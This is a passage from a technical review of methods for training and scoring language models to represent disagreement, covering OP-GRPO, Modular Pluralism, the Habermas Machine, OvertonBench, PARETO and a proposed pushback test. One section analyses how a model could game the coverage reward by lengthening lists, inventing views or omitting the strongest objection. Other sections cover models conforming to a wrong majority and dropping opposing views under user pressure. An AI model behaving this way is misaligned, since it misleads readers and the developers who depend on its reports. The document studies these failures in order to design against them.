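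The lead over Modular Pluralism also depends on the measure. Fu and colleagues repeated the test with two other scoring models and report that OP-GRPO won throughout. But Modular Pluralism averaged 26.0 with one of them on questions with ten reference views, slightly ahead of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (25.8) and the smaller one (24.0). On OvertonBench, an external test built from opinions people wrote themselves, Modular Pluralism scored 0.389 and the two trained Qwen models scored 0.359 and 0.342. Training still improved on prompting, by 0.033 and 0.047. Training's advantage over prompting therefore seems more dependable than its advantage over using several models.

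It is also unclear how much each training stage contributes, because the main comparison does not include a model that was only fine-tuned. The summaries did keep improving during reinforcement learning, the second stage, so it evidently helps.

### How a model could game this reward

Fu and colleagues observed one form of gaming when they removed the uniqueness reward. The 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept growing after about 20 training steps, because a longer list has more chances to match a reference view. With the uniqueness reward, answer length stabilized. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage raised uniqueness by about one percentage point but cut the coverage score on five-view questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

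The uniqueness reward discourages repetition, but not irrelevant or invented views. Suppose a model matches four of five reference views and adds ten distinct views that nobody holds. It still earns 2.0, because the reward doesn't include validity, the share of its views that people hold or find defensible. Its validity would be only 4 in 14, or 29%. One sample answer suggests that this problem can occur in practice. Asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model listed ten views, including a "right to privacy". The question came from the set with five reference views, so at most half of the ten could have matched. Some of the others may be reasonable views that the reference list lacks, so a developer who adds a penalty for unmatched views should first have people check them.

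The steps create another loophole because coverage of 0.8 already earns the full 1.5, so a model can leave out one view in five, or two in ten, without losing reward. All reference views count equally, so the omitted view could be the strongest objection. If every answer in a group omits the same view and earns 2.0, the comparison does not favour including it.

Training can also produce a good list but a poor summary, which is the part people read. Coverage and uniqueness depend on the list, and the only reward for the content of the summary is the 0.05 for reusing names. A summary could name every view but explain half of them badly. Fu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the summaries improved along with the lists, but a developer who trains for longer should check that this continues.

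The reward doesn't measure how good the arguments are, even when the list of views is honest. A weak statement of a view can be similar enough to the reference to match it, and two sentences about the same subject may score as similar even when they take opposite sides. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer replies to an objection. In another sample answer, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the summary links more than ten considerations with phrases such as "on the other hand", but it doesn't relate the duty to obey the law to the claim that the victims deserve compensation. A reader also can't learn who holds either view, because the labels name values instead of people.

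Hardly anybody disputes that people may play video games when they have no work, so a model that has learned to produce ten perspectives on that question may do the same for a settled fact. OP-GRPO trains the model to list views but not to judge whether a question is contested. A developer should therefore include settled questions in the training data and reward plain answers to them.

### Giving each view its own writer

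In Modular Pluralism, Feng and colleagues trained six copies of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of news or social media text from the political left, centre or right. When a question arrives, each copy writes a comment. The main model then receives all six comments and writes the answer.

Feng and colleagues measured what share of the ValuePrism values for each situation appeared in the answers. Their system raised this share by 68.5% on average. They also asked five people to compare pairs of answers, and these people more often chose the system's answers as the more pluralistic. The main model generally stayed faithful to the comments, so adding a community model can supply a missing perspective.

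This is the closest a model comes to a court in which each dissenting judge writes her own opinion. A model trained on one community's writing may present that community's case in its own terms, including arguments that a general-purpose model would soften. But the user sees only a single text, which the main model writes from the separate comments. It is instructed to comment on the situation "with the help of the following passages", and no instruction requires it to keep disagreements clear. A developer could instead show the strongest dissenting comment beside the answer and note which texts the model that wrote it was trained on.

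The choice of communities also determines which disagreements can appear. Six political corpora might serve well for a question about taxes, but none is likely to contain the case that villagers would make against closing their maternity unit. Wu and Bodhwani warn that if every component counts equally, splitting one camp into two components doubles its influence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

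### The Habermas Machine and its critics

Another system obtains the dissent from people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator for groups discussing social and political issues in Britain. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

1. Each participant writes an opinion.
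2. A language model drafts candidate group statements from the opinions.
3. A second model, trained on people's ratings, predicts how far each participant would endorse each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose a statement.
4. Participants write critiques of the statement, and the system revises it in response.

Over 5,000 people took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that they chose the machine's statements over those of human mediators a little over 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements clearer and less biased. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the statements revised after the critique round won more approval, even after allowing for the extra time and effort people had put in.

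In the same paper, the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support tended to increase more for majority positions than for minority ones. These findings are compatible, because a minority can get extra space in a statement while the group's opinions move toward the majority's. Participants may have found the majority's case better once they understood it, or they may have settled for seeing their objection mentioned.

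The critique round resembles the way appeals judges circulate a draft opinion. But an American court publishes any dissent that remains, while the Habermas Machine produces one statement, and its designers trained it to maximize group approval. When the group stays divided, that training favours wording both camps can accept. Such wording may be a real compromise, or it may just be vague, as can happen at the EU's court.

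*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews this criticism, citing Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas himself understood it. It also concludes that measuring endorsement is not enough, because participants should be able to trace how the system represented them and contest the result. This would be useful in an assistant too, because the villagers could see which sentence stood for their objection and correct it.

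Later work has tried to reduce the demands on participants, who must read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but unless each person checks what their representative wrote, it loses the sincere critiques that made the original process valuable. *Habermolt* also describes two alternatives that suit contested questions better. The first, an online tool called Pol.is, groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, which keeps the divisions visible. The second, developed by other researchers, is a method for choosing several statements that together represent a population's opinions proportionally.

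### Whether several models are several opinions

An assistant built from several models can mislead its developer if the models all miss the same view. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two large collections. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using better models from several companies may therefore not make their errors independent.

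Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as an error if it departed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or 2.18. However many judges of this kind one adds, the figure cannot exceed $1/0.391$, about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member, give or take a fraction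 of a point, and on two other datasets it did worse.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but 15 people guessing at random among four options would include a correct guess about 99% of the time. A minority answer is therefore worth showing to readers only if it comes with a reason.

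These tests all have right answers, or at least majority ones, so they do not directly measure whether models omit the same views on contested questions. A developer can measure that by recording which reference views each model omits and then applying Kohli's formula. If six drafting models had an average correlation of 0.5 in their omissions, they would be equivalent to $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.5)$, or about 1.7, independent drafters. The six community models in Modular Pluralism would be good ones to test first because they all began as copies of Mistral.

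### What happens when the models talk to one another

Letting models discuss a question can reduce their independence further. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 openly available models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The figure rose to 16.7% if the peers belonged to the model's own group, even an arbitrary one such as "Group Blue", and fell to 7.6% if they belonged to another.

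The researchers then added one peer who gave the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments on people, a single such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from another, conformity rose to 21.4%. Adding one dissenting agent therefore does not reliably protect the others from a mistaken majority.

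Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win. They compared what each agent said in a discussion with what it answered when asked separately and told that nobody would see the answer. (They do not claim that the private answer is a belief.) Three rates matter in their model:

- $c$ is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer anyway.
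- $a$ is how often an agent that does so also switches its private answer.
- $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents who state their own view and see dissent move to the correct answer.

Starting from a small correct minority, the number of correct agents grows if $(1-c)\gamma > ca$, which means that $c$ must be below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so a group can recover from a wrong majority if its members hide their disagreement 40% of the time, but not if they hide it 70% of the time.

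In experiments with nine models, the gain from discussion generally shrank as groups moved above their threshold. The main task was a hidden profile, like the one the students in Munich faced. Models hid their private answers less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. But when the researchers forced four models to state their private answers every time, only one group gained, because the other three models' public and private answers already agreed.

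The groups gained more from discussion when the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. With it on, models more readily adopted the majority's answer in private and tended to share facts that supported their own choice. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning instead halved conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%. The tasks may explain the difference, since Soffer's models could often work out the answer themselves, while Mansuri's needed a fact that another agent held. Contested questions are usually more like Mansuri's tasks, because one side's sources may lack what the other side knows.

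*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups, especially groups of language models, can quickly lose their best answer by following a worse majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that gave in still represented their original premise in their internal activity. Saving that premise before the discussion starts is simpler than recovering it from internal activity later. Each model should write its first draft without seeing the others' drafts, using different source material where possible, and the final answer should draw on those drafts as well as the group's conclusion.

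### Targets that still lack a training method

What OP-GRPO trains best is coverage, which the seven target behaviours presuppose. For the targets themselves, the methods above offer much less:

| Target | Closest tested training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fair statement | OP-GRPO rewards similarity to a reference view; Modular Pluralism trains on communities' own texts | Approval from people who hold the view |
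| Reply | None | A reward that depends on how the answer treats the objection |
| Opposing drafts | Modular Pluralism has separate models write before the main one | A conclusion that a weaker draft could change |
| Triggered challenge | None; *Against Homogeneous Consensus* offers a design without training | Examples of when to challenge and when not to |
| Independence check | None | Examples of copied and of well-founded agreement |
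| Attribution | Wu and Bodhwani describe models trained on survey data to predict how groups answer | A source for the figure, since a prediction is not a survey |
| Persistence | None | Training on conversations in which users push back |

The Habermas Machine comes close to training a model to reply to critiques, because it revises its statement after receiving them. But the reward is based on approval of the whole statement, so a revision that flatters the critics could earn as much reward as one that answers them.

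A reward for replies is possible in principle. The following is a proposal and remains untested. For each training question, the developer writes two versions of the background documents that differ in one fact. In the maternity example, the first version would include a study showing that women in labour often reach the regional hospital too late, so the villagers' objection is sound. In the second, the study would show that they arrive in time, so the objection fails. The model answers both versions, and a grader checks whether each answer states the objection and whether it then concedes or rebuts it. A concession counts only if it changes the recommendation, for example by adding a condition. The pair of answers earns:

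- +1 if the model concedes the sound objection and uses the study to rebut the failed one
- 0 if it concedes both or rebuts both
- −1 if it gets them the wrong way round, or if either answer leaves the objection out

Let $c_s$ be how often the model concedes when the objection is sound, and $c_f$ how often it concedes when the objection fails. If the model always states the objection and treats the two versions independently, its average reward is

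$$c_s(1 - c_f) - (1 - c_s)c_f = c_s - c_f$$

A model that always concedes, always rebuts, or guesses scores 0 on average. A model that concedes 80% of sound objections and 30% of failed ones scores 0.5. The developer could sample several pairs for each question and compare them with each other, as OP-GRPO does with single answers.

A model might learn to look for the one planted fact instead of weighing the evidence, so the developer should also test it on real, unaltered documents. The grader could mistake a polite phrase for a concession, so people would have to check a sample of its decisions. The larger limitation is that the method works only for objections that a fact can defeat. If the villagers would rather accept some extra risk than give birth far from their families, no study can show that they are wrong. The developer would have to ask them whether the answer addressed their objection.

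## Scoring how well an answer represents the disagreement

Whatever training a developer chooses, somebody has to check the answers that result. Checking the range of views takes two numbers: coverage, the share of the reference views that an answer represents, and validity, the share of its views that people hold or find defensible. If $H$ is the set of reference views and $M$ is the set of views in the model's answer, Wu and Bodhwani define them as

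$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|} \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

The overlap, $M \cap H$, contains the views that appear in both sets. Suppose the reference set for the question about car-free streets has five views, and a model's first draft has four, three of which match.

| Version of the answer | Views in it | Views that match | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
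| First draft | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| First draft plus six guesses | 10 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| The two safest views only | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |

The guesses raise coverage because two of them happen to be right, but the reader has to get through five views that nobody holds. Cutting the answer to its two safest views makes it fully valid but leaves out most of the dispute. A reward based mainly on coverage, like OP-GRPO's, pushes a model toward the longest version, while a developer who mostly fears complaints about invented opinions will tend to favor the shortest.

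Both numbers also depend on careful counting. If the first draft stated each of its three good views twice and the tester did not notice, its validity would appear to be 6/7, or 86%. Gaps in the reference list can also distort the score, because a view that many people hold but nobody put on the list will count as invalid.

### Asking the people who hold the view

In OvertonBench, the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and to match the country's mix of party supporters. They used 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant got three questions at random, and for each one did the following:

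1. They wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions that other participants had written.

A program adapted from Pol.is groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one view. An answer covers a view if the group's mean rating of it is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to its group's size.

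One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the votes produced six views. Suppose an answer represents two of them, that stricter laws would reduce violence (about 61% of participants) and that some regulation is compatible with the right to bear arms (about 5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models covered none of the views.

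The groups reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But only about 60 people answered each question, so a group with 5% of them has three people, and a single rating can decide whether its view counts as covered. For example, the view is covered if the three give ratings of 5, 4 and 3, but not if they give 5, 4 and 2.

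Some groups are even smaller. On a question about treating Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight views, for a score of 0.50, but its weighted score was only 0.068. With about 59 participants, a weighted score of 0.068 corresponds to four people, so each of the four views belonged to one person, and the answer failed to represent the groups containing the other 55 or so. Developers should look at both scores together and be wary of any view held by only one or two people.

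### The scores, and who is missing from them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report scores of 0.35 to 0.41 after adjusting for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Google's Gemma 3 lowest, but only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would explain.

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. The formal definition counts a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but the test uses their mean rating. If six of a view's ten holders feel fully represented (5) and four don't feel represented at all (1), the mean is 3.4 and the view counts as missed.

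The weighted scores are more worrying. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. So models often fail to represent the most common view, not just the rare ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may vary more in large groups, which would make it harder for an answer to reach the threshold.

If a view counts as covered whenever at least one of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted. None of the models covered the remaining 31% or so of the views, so combining several models may not give full coverage. A system that merged the eight answers might also score below 0.687, because a group that felt represented by one model's answer might not feel represented by a blend.

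The ranking of models depends on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 last (0.219). On the questions about everyday values, DeepSeek V3 came first (0.492) and o4-mini second to last (0.395). A developer building an assistant for town councils should therefore collect ratings on council questions instead of relying on a general ranking.

### An automated judge that puts the seventh model first

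Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to predict them. For each participant, Gemini was given the opinion the person had written and their ratings of other models' answers, and it predicted their rating of a new answer. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini's predictions were only slightly more accurate.

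The paper's main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores for the models and the human scores on the 15 political questions. This figure overstates how well the judge matches people, because the researchers replaced human ratings with predictions for only one model at a time before recalculating the ranking. Seven of the eight scores in every ranking still came from people.

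Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores alone gives a much weaker result, with a rank correlation to the human order of about 0.26, calculated from the published scores. The correlation is low mostly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. Without that model it is about 0.68, still too low for choosing between models of similar quality. The judge may be more useful for comparing successive versions of one model, since it might misjudge them all in the same way, but the developer would have to check that against human judgments.

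The judge also needs opinions and ratings from real participants on every question, so it can score new models but not answers on new topics. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes an alternative called PluralEval, which extracts opinions from online discussions and has a model decide which of them an answer expresses. This is easier to extend to new topics, but the people who hold the views don't judge the answers.

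All eight models date from early 2025 or before. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used the judge to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both below o4-mini, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven. These scores are tentative because the judge misplaced Claude so badly. Their project page still summarizes only the original eight models, so there is no human OvertonScore for current ones. Scores from Fu and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they tested small models and introduced an "adjusted" setting that modifies the judge prompt for answers with several perspectives.

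### PARETO and maximum equal approval

OvertonBench measures whether people find their own view in an answer, but not what they think of the whole answer, which also contains views they reject. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured that in a dataset called PARETO. They propose that a neutral answer to a controversial question wins as much approval as possible from the opposing sides while keeping their approval equal.

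Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' average approval of an answer $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some answers are plainly inferior, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Discarding these leaves a set called the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

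$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

The researchers chose 20 American disputes about values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts. Some prompts were neutral and others were angry. Five models answered all 200 prompts in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three special versions, two that each argued for one side and a "balanced" one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

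In all, 7,434 Americans took part. Each stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer on each, and rated seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response", from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). That produced 208,152 ratings. Participants did not know which model had written an answer. These are the average approval scores over the 20 issues:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
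|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Equal approval from both sides is not enough. The two sides' approval of Grok's default answers was as even as their approval of the balanced answers, but both sides liked the balanced ones better, so Grok is not on the frontier on these averages. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 individual issues and had maximum equal approval on 12.

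Participants approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers that argued their own side. Conservatives' average approval was 0.74 for an answer on their side and 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' was 0.75 and 0.69, a drop of about 8% in each case. Ratings of whether the answer was fair fell by at most 2%. Approval fell further on some topics, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there simply were not two sides to consider.

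Still, the average approval of 0.68 is only moderate, falling between "neither" (0.5) and "agree" (0.75).

The default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. The direction varied by issue, though, and most models' default answers on school vouchers and hate speech won more approval from the conservative side. Grok leaned toward liberals on abortion and toward conservatives on deportation, and these leans cancelled out, leaving almost no lean on average. A developer who reports only an average could easily miss these differences between issues.

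The winning format is essentially the two-sided list that an assistant might give a councillor about closing a maternity unit. Neither paragraph has to answer the other or identify who holds the view. PARETO shows that people tolerate seeing the other side's case, but it cannot show whether they would prefer an answer that also dealt with the objections, because nobody wrote one for them to rate. Some might, since people seldom disliked the balanced answers, but those who did complained about clarity and false balance more often than people who disliked other answers.

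The study also assumed two sides to every issue. The definition allows for more, but somebody has to decide which groups count. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical rule under which any sufficiently large group with similar opinions gets a representative position. With room for four positions, a like-minded quarter of the population would get one. The parents in a few outlying villages would not qualify unless the developer surveyed the affected area separately.

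### How the developers test their own models

Anthropic tests whether models are even-handed by giving them pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for one defending Republican healthcare policy. The version it published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

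A model can get a perfect score on this measure without surfacing any disagreement. If it writes equally good one-sided essays for a Democrat and a Republican, the pair is even-handed, but each user sees only one side. This is fair to people who asked for an essay, but the score doesn't measure how the model answers open questions. Anthropic's separate measure of opposing perspectives comes closer, and both Anthropic models scored below 50% on it in the same test. Anthropic has since described Claude Opus 4.8 as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

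The grading is fairly consistent. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But consistent graders can make the same mistakes, and human disagreement about fairness may be informative. A grader looking for bias can evidently miss evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

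The most recent even-handedness scores are close to 100%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many prompt pairs that result was based on or who graded them. It ran its own test of two Claude models on 36 pairs, and a judge from another company passed them on 34 to 36. That is too few pairs to confirm 99%, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. If the scores are right, this test can no longer distinguish between good models.

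OpenAI instead looks for bias within each answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 grades every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), considering five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
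- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI lists one-sided coverage, the fault that matters most here, among the three most common. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is little evidence about the ones that do.

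Meta has published less about its method. When it released Llama 4 in 2025, it said that it wanted the model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue and that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 had slightly higher coverage than Llama 4 on both sets of questions. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that reducing the model's lean made it represent more views.

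Stray and colleagues criticize all three companies for using opaque methods, reducing politics to one American axis, and not measuring what people think of the answers. The charge of opacity is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. The other two criticisms are sound. Not measuring what people think of the answers is the most serious problem for a developer who wants to know whether people recognize their own views in them.

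### Why a better score on one measure can mean a worse score on another

An answer that represents more views can look more biased. In an earlier study of perceived slant, people compared pairs of answers to political questions and said which party each favoured. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business summary, users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared those slant ratings with their own scores for the seven models and 15 questions common to both studies. People tended to see models with higher coverage as more slanted ($r = -0.41$ between coverage and neutrality).

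With only seven models, a correlation at least that large would turn up by chance about a third of the time, so *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) goes too far in treating it as proof that pluralism differs from centrism. The two do differ, but by definition. An answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out the case for every position, but then it covers none of the disagreement. If it gives the strongest case for each position, some readers will dislike parts of it and may take those parts for the model's own opinion.

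Approval can also conflict with coverage. Suppose an assistant has two drafts of its answer about the maternity unit. One leaves out the villagers' charge that closure would move the danger to the road, and the other includes it. With invented figures:

| Draft | Views covered | Approval from supporters of closure | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the charge | 2 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
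| With the charge | 3 of 3 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Both drafts are on the frontier, since each side prefers a different one. Maximum equal approval selects the draft without the charge, and coverage selects the draft with it. The councillor needs the draft with the charge, because the charge identifies a risk that nobody has measured. Training an assistant on approval would teach it to smooth over disagreement by leaving out points that people find unwelcome.

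This risk has limits. A refusal has no slant but also gets little approval, and PARETO's participants complained about generic talking points and praised answers for engaging with a controversy. Scoring by approval therefore penalizes empty answers. But it can still reward tactfully leaving out a true objection, and this incentive grows the more the objection upsets the other side.

Stray and colleagues fairly object that adding another view can never lower an answer's coverage, however long and unreadable the answer gets. They also found that participants' ratings on all their statements correlated strongly with one another, including ratings of whether the answer included the participant's own view. OvertonBench's ratings may therefore partly reflect whether people liked the answer, even though they were asked about representation.

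A sensible compromise is to aim for coverage and validity, with approval as a minimum requirement. For every issue in PARETO, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so a developer could accept any answer that does so and choose among them by coverage. This rule selects the draft that includes the villagers' charge. The threshold is a judgment call, and a developer might reasonably set it lower for a subject like abortion.

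### A scorecard for the target behaviours

Neither benchmark can detect false balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and PARETO contains only disputes about values. A model that presented two sides to every question, including whether vaccines cause autism, would lose no points on either. A developer needs a separate set of settled questions and should record how often the model answers them plainly.

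Neither benchmark measures validity, although OvertonBench could be extended to do so. Its participants already vote on one another's opinions, so a developer could add the views from a model's answer to the same pool, without labelling them as the model's, and count how many get any support. People may also think a view is defensible without holding it, so the ballot would need an option such as "I disagree, but this is defensible".

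The scorecard below assigns a measure to each of the seven target behaviours. Only the measures for fair statement and attribution draw on published methods, and the rest are proposals that still need testing.

| Target | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fair statement | OvertonBench ratings from people who hold the view | People rate whether the view is represented, but not whether they would accept the wording |
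| 2. Reply | How often the model concedes a sound objection, minus how often it concedes a failed one | No results; Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives counts an acknowledgement without a reply |
| 3. Opposing drafts | How often the conclusion changes when a tester weakens the draft that supports it | No results |
| 4. Triggered challenge | Rate of challenges on high-stakes questions, minus the rate on routine ones | A set of questions that people have labelled by stakes |
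| 5. Independence check | Share of source sets in which the model correctly identifies copies | A set that mixes copied reports with separate studies |
| 6. Attribution | Share of views with a named group of holders and a figure that matches its source, or an admission that there is none | Neither benchmark checks who an answer says holds a view; survey comparisons check figures, but only where surveys exist |
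| 7. Persistence | Coverage of a second answer, after the user complains without giving evidence | Both benchmarks score single answers |

Developers should report these results separately, along with coverage, validity and the rate of plain answers to settled questions. Averaging them would let a model make up for ignoring every objection by listing many views. The most urgent measure to add is whether answers include replies to objections, because the two-paragraph format that did best in PARETO doesn't require any, and developers who optimize for the existing scores will probably end up with that format.

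## Testing whether disagreement survives the user's opinion and helps the reader

OvertonBench and PARETO score one answer to one question, but people using an assistant often say what they think and argue when they dislike the reply. An assistant that reports five views to someone who hasn't shared an opinion may report only two to someone who has. A tester has to carry out a whole conversation to find out whether this happens.

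### A pushback test

The following procedure is a proposal that combines parts of several published tests:

1. Choose a contested question that has a list of reference views, and ask it neutrally.
2. In new conversations, state an opinion along with the question. Use opposite opinions in separate conversations.
3. Push back for three turns without offering evidence. The user repeats the opinion, sounds annoyed and tells the assistant to stop hedging. In the neutral conversations, the user asks three harmless follow-up questions instead, because an assistant may drop views simply as a conversation gets longer.
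4. End every conversation by asking for a 150-word summary of the question to send to a colleague. This gives the tester texts of similar length to compare.
5. Run each conversation ten times and record which reference views appear in each summary.

Some conversations in which the user states an opinion should skip the third step, to isolate the opinion's effect. Here are invented results for the question about car-free streets, with six reference views and a user who favours expansion. Each number is a count of summaries out of ten.

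| Reference view | Neutral user | Opinion stated | Opinion stated, then pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people die on the roads | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The air is cleaner | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Children have room to play | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Some disabled residents need a vehicle at the door | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Traffic moves to the next street | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Shops lose customers who drive | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Coverage | 80% | 72% | 52% |

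The fall in coverage understates the problem. The three views that favour expansion appear 25 times out of a possible 30 both with a neutral user and after pushback, but the three objections fall from 23 appearances to 6. A tester should therefore report each side separately. Ten runs are enough to show that the traffic objection nearly disappears (from 8 to 1), but its earlier fall from 8 to 5 could easily be chance.

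Conversations with an opponent of expansion help to show why the assistant left out the three objections. If it leaves out the arguments for expansion instead, it is following the user's opinion, but if it leaves out the same three objections, it is probably biased toward expansion itself.

The tester should also run a version in which the user supplies good evidence, such as traffic counts from the neighbouring streets. The summary should still include the objection, but the assistant's assessment should change to reflect the evidence. An assistant that never changes its assessment would pass the first version and fail this one.

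### What happens when the user states a belief

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) report that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes, and that they mainly leave out views that oppose the user's. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 threads from Reddit communities that discuss economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, groups those that mean the same thing into reference views, and uses a language model to match answers to these views.

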